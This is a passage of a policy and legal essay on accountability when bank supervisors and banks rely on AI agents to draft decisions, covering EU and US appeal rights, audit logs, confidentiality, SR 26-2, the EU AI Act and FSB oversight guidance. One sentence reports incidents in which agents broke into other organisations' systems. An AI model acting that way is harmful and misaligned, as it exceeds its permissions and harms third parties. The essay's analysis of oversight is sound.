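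If the bank seeks damages, it must sue the ECB, which the EU treaties require to compensate for damage its staff cause in their work. The analyst's signature does not make her personally liable to the bank. The bank would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, which is much harder than proving a mistake.

### Why an American bank has less help from the courts

An American bank has some of the same rights at the start. When the OCC proposes a higher minimum for a particular bank, OCC rules require the agency to explain why, and the bank normally has 30 days to respond. A bank that learned of the 92% could correct it in that response.

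Since 1994, federal law has also required each banking agency to offer an internal appeal against significant supervisory findings, including examination ratings. The official who hears the appeal cannot report to the official who made the finding. Hill (2015), in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong*, found that banks seldom used these appeals, and argued for making them more independent. A bank has to keep working with its examiners after an appeal, whatever the result, so it may prefer to accept a small mistake.

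A bank has little chance of overturning its capital requirement in court. A 1983 statute lets an agency set whatever minimum capital level it "in its discretion, deems to be necessary or appropriate" for a bank. In *FDIC v. Bank of Coushatta* (1991), a federal appeals court concluded that this wording gives judges no standard to apply, so they cannot review the level an agency chooses. Banks can still bring constitutional claims. In *Builders Bank v. FDIC* (2017), another appeals court accepted that capital was beyond review but left open a challenge to other parts of a CAMELS rating.

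The same wrong row could therefore lead the EU courts to overturn a decision, yet never come before a judge in the United States. A bank there is also unlikely to win damages, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) that the government is immune from claims over supervisors' policy judgements. The bank might argue that reading the wrong row is not a policy judgement, but the agency would reply that raising the requirement was one. American supervisors who use AI drafts have more reason to build strong checks of their own, because an outside check is less likely.

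### Whether drafts, prompts and logs belong to the file

In the example, the agent's log would settle the dispute, because it records which row the agent read. The ECB's procedural regulation defines the file as all documents that the ECB obtained, produced or assembled during the procedure, whatever the storage medium. Read literally, this definition covers the prompt, the log and each draft. But the right of access excludes confidential information, which may include internal documents. Most likely, the log belongs to the file but the bank still can't see it. The General Court can order the ECB to produce documents, so a log that the bank never saw during the hearing may appear in court.

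American law makes a similar distinction. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), a federal appeals court held that documents from an agency's internal deliberations are normally not part of the record that judges review. A separate privilege protects examiners' opinions about banks but generally not facts. A draft calling a bank's managers evasive looks like opinion rather than fact, unlike a log entry recording that an AI agent read row 12. An agent's written "reasoning" mixes fact and opinion, so courts would have to decide how to classify it.

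Legal scholars disagree about how much the affected party needs to see. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that government systems should keep audit trails of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted officials who hear appeals to explain in detail how much they relied on a computer's output. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argued that American law mainly requires an agency to justify its decision, which it can usually do without revealing everything about the software.

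Coglianese and Lehr's position works for the wrong ratio, because a good statement of reasons would be enough. It works less well for omissions. If the agent never opened the bank's recovery plan, the statement would not mention the plan, and only the log would show why. A reasonable compromise would be to give the bank a list of the documents and figures the agent used and keep the drafts internal.

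The authority has to keep the logs long enough for a court challenge, regardless of who may read them. In the Crédit Lyonnais case, the Court of Justice gave its judgment four years after the ECB's 2019 decision. In that time, a commercial provider may have withdrawn the model that wrote a disputed draft. The authority should therefore save the inputs, output and model version when the model writes the draft, because rerunning the prompt years later would test a different system.

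### Confidential data and outside model providers

Supervisors hold information that could start a bank run if it leaked. EU law binds them to professional secrecy. They may generally disclose confidential information only in a form that does not identify individual banks, apart from listed exceptions such as exchanges between authorities. A supervisor that sends a bank's returns to an outside company's model therefore needs a legal basis and a contract that controls who can read, store and reuse the data.

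American banks also face limits on sharing examination reports, which remain the agency's property even when stored on the bank's computers. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, a bank may share such information with a service provider only if the provider needs it for its work and has agreed to confidentiality terms in a written contract. An employee who pastes an examiner's finding into a public chatbot to draft a reply would probably break these rules.

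A supervisor that keeps its model in-house can still leak one bank's confidential information to another. Suppose an analyst asks an agent that can search the files of 100 banks why one bank's funding looks weak. The agent may write that a named competitor pays less for deposits, a fact it found in the competitor's confidential return. If that sentence stays in the draft decision, the bank will learn what its competitor reported in confidence. The agent's logs could reveal the same kind of information, so the supervisor would need to redact them before the bank could read them.

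Outside providers also make it harder to tell who caused an error. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, warned in a draft report of 10 June 2026 that providers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. A bank or authority could test a tool in March and have staff sign off on a different model's work in April. A contract can require notice and perhaps compensation, but the authority still has a duty to give correct reasons.

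### US guidance that leaves out language models

American regulators replaced their main guidance on banks' models on 17 April 2026, for the first time in 15 years. The Federal Reserve published the joint text as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, and the OCC published it as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is for banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion of assets, and sets no rules for the agencies' own tools.

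The guidance covers how banks develop, test, monitor and control models. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such theories. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI because they consider it new and fast-changing.

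As a result, the guidance covers only part of an AI-assisted credit memo. A random forest that estimates a borrower's chance of default fits the definition. The guidance does not cover the language model that writes up the result or the code that divides debt by earnings. All three errors in the draft about Halden, the pump manufacturer, would fall in the uncovered part.

Banks still have to control these tools. The sentence after the exclusion tells banks to let their own risk management and governance practices guide the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out, as quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by Roval AI, which sells to banks. This is sensible but vague, since a bank could read it as a reason to test its drafts against source documents or as permission to simply add a signature box.

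The guidance is also weak where it applies. The OCC states that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to KPMG (2026), examiners can criticise a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to violations of law. An examiner who finds that a bank never tested its drafting tool would thus have to link this to unsafe lending, which may be hard before any loans go bad.

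The agencies plan to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned on 9 July. Leaving agents out for now is reasonable because detailed rules written in April could already be out of date. But this excludes the tools whose testing methods are least settled, and banks probably need the most help with those.

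### The EU AI Act and older banking rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including those listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (people, not companies), except systems used to detect fraud. A tool that drafts a memo on a limited company such as Halden therefore falls outside the list. A tool that assesses a sole trader for a loan is probably covered, and one that assesses a small company might be if it also scores the owner who guarantees the loan.

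The high-risk list does not include prudential supervision. The Act's preamble also states that systems which EU law provides for calculating banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. An early-warning model for banks also assesses companies rather than people. Among supervisors' tools, the closest to a listed use is software such as Heimdall, which checks questionnaires about proposed bank managers. The list includes systems for recruiting and selecting staff, but a supervisor vets a candidate whom the bank has already chosen, so that entry probably does not apply.

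For systems on the list, the Act requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

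An older banking rule, Article 174 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, already covers corporate credit. Banks that use statistical models to rate companies or people for capital purposes must add human judgement and oversight, including reviews that aim to find and limit errors from the models' weaknesses. But the rule concerns the rating, so a memo could state the correct rating and still get other facts wrong.

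The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for EU supervisors, goes further in its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020). Under the guidelines, banks that use automated models for credit decisions should be able to trace and audit inputs and outputs, and should have procedures for overriding a model and escalating doubts. The EBA wrote this before banks used language models to draft memos, but the demand for traceable inputs and outputs suits that use well. In 2025, the EBA compared the AI Act with banking law and found no significant contradictions.

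A company that is refused a loan gains little from these rules, since they mostly govern the bank's relations with its supervisor. Companies have a modest right under the American rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which let even a large business ask for a written statement of the reasons for a refusal. As with the supervisor's decision, a specific reason lets the person who knows the facts correct mistakes about them.

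### Oversight that does not scale

The FSB's draft recommends practices to banks and other financial firms. It lists misconceptions that weaken oversight, including the belief that human involvement ensures oversight is effective. It also warns that as firms use agents more, people cannot practically monitor the agents' decisions in real time, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and err at any of them.

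The FSB's draft describes six forms of oversight. It does not address supervisors' own tools, but the six forms can be tested on the case of the misread liquidity figure.

| Form | What people do | Would it catch the 92%? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Yes, if the reviewer checks the row |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from monitoring software | Yes, if the software recalculates the ratio from the return |
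| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when needed | Only if the case is sampled or the agent reports low confidence |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much agents may do | No, but they could bar agents from calculating ratios |
| Kill switch | Stop the system or limit it | No, it only prevents further errors |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from those affected | Yes, if the reasons state the figure |

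The second form is the most promising for checking figures. A separate program that recomputes every ratio is inexpensive, and its accuracy doesn't drop with repetition. The check is much less reliable if it is done by another language model that tends to make the same errors as the first. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, some securities regulators are also trying out AI that assesses other AI, which IOSCO calls "AI as a judge".

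Under the draft, institutions and individuals retain "ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring. Given the warning about scale, someone could have to answer for thousands of agent actions that nobody could have watched. The FSB partly addresses this problem by making oversight measurable. It recommends recording overrides, rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigating those who approve everything unchanged. It also wants someone other than the developers to monitor a system after launch.

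The final version of 15 October 2026 is stricter on agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' abilities can change when they gain new tools or prompts, so an approval given at launch may not stay valid.

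The change of wording matters for responsibility. A manager can normally rely on an experienced employee to ask when an instruction makes no sense. An agent that has produced 500 correct ratios may still take the wrong row in the next return if the layout has changed, and report the result with the same confidence. It would be sensible to require a person to recalculate the ratio whenever the supervisor's agent concludes that a bank has breached a legal minimum, before the draft goes further.

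National authorities take a similar view of banks' responsibility. In its *Risk Monitor 2023*, FINMA told Swiss institutions that they cannot delegate responsibility for decisions to AI or to third parties. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which firms would rate each AI use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Rating reliance is useful because one bank can use a drafting tool to produce a first sketch while another uses the same tool to produce the only analysis anyone reads.

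### What American examiners ask banks

American examiners have been asking questions in the absence of AI-specific rules. Reports in June and October 2026 describe the questions, but both rely on unnamed sources, and the agencies did not comment.

In June, according to CNA, the OCC and the Federal Reserve asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and customer checks. They wanted to know who has the authority to intervene, whether the bank can shut a system down, and whether a tool can reach or infer data beyond its permissions. They also asked about vendors' subcontractors and how the bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach. One source said that AI now comes up in every bank examination.

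By October, regulators had turned their questions towards agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can trace and audit agents' decisions. Examiners also asked whether people remain involved in key decisions. Much of the questioning concerned cybersecurity, after several incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' systems. The regulators were still gathering information.

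These are good questions about control, but a bank could answer them all well and still sign memos full of wrong figures. Its drafting agent might stay within its permissions, log every step, stop on command and have a human approver who misses the errors. Neither report mentions examiners asking what share of errors the approvers catch. Examiners could easily add that question, and a bank could estimate the share by planting errors in its own drafts and counting how many its approvers find.

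### When the signer could not have found the error

Whether it is fair or useful to blame the person who signs a drafted decision depends on what she could have done. Outsiders can see from her signature whom to ask, and signing may make her more careful. Supporters of sign-off often go further and argue that it settles accountability because a named person has taken responsibility.

In the example, the analyst had the return in front of her and could have seen that the ratio needs net outflows. If she had time to check, it is reasonable to hold her responsible. But if the supervisor's intake software had swapped the two rows' labels before she or the agent saw them, she could not have found the error however long she checked. The link would open the mislabelled table, the division would be correct, and she would have no access to the bank's original file.

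A simple calculation shows why punishing her would not help. Let *e* be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, *d* the amount by which careful checking raises the chance of finding it, *F* the cost to the analyst of signing an error, and *w* the cost to her of checking. Checking is worth her while when

*edF* > *w*.

If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and checking raises the chance of finding it by 60 percentage points, the penalty *F* must be more than about 33 times *w*. A somewhat heavier penalty might make a careless analyst check. With the swapped labels, checking does not raise the chance of finding the error (*d* is zero), so no penalty is large enough. The analyst can only refuse to sign, or sign and hope the draft has no serious error.

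In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a drafted decision, that is the team that built the intake software, or the official who approved the tool without testing it on real returns. A signature at the end of the process draws attention away from both. The title of Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) refers to people who take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Green makes a similar objection to human oversight policies.

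Even within one bank, some signers can have a better excuse than others. The FSB's draft describes a medium-sized bank whose assistant for small-business lending extracts financial data with over 80% accuracy and prepares a preliminary proposal in 15 minutes instead of more than a day. At 80% accuracy, four of 20 extracted figures would be wrong. An approver who knows the accuracy rate and has the borrower's accounts can hardly claim to be surprised by an error, but one who has only the finished proposal and has heard that the tool works well has a much better excuse.

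If signers were always excused because they could not have known about a mistake, they would have a reason to avoid finding out, and each person in a long chain could blame the one before. British law on senior bank managers offers a way to deal with this. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area if they prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A manager would have a good defence if they had a drafting tool tested and acted on the results, but a weak one if they never asked whether it had been tested.

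The problem is worst for members of the ECB's Governing Council, who adopt a decision by not objecting and have seen far less of the file than the analyst has. They answer for the institution's decision and for having a process that catches errors such as a wrong liquidity ratio, but nobody expects them to recalculate the ratio themselves.

Sign-off forms could reflect this difference by recording what each person checked. The analyst might sign that she compared every ratio with the bank's return but did not verify the return itself. The official who approved the tool would sign for its test results, including its error rate on returns with a new layout. The head of the team would sign that the analyst had enough time and access to the documents. If the bank then proved that its ratio was 120%, the supervisor would correct the decision no matter who was at fault. The forms would show which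 check had failed, or that nobody had been asked to do the check that would have caught the error.
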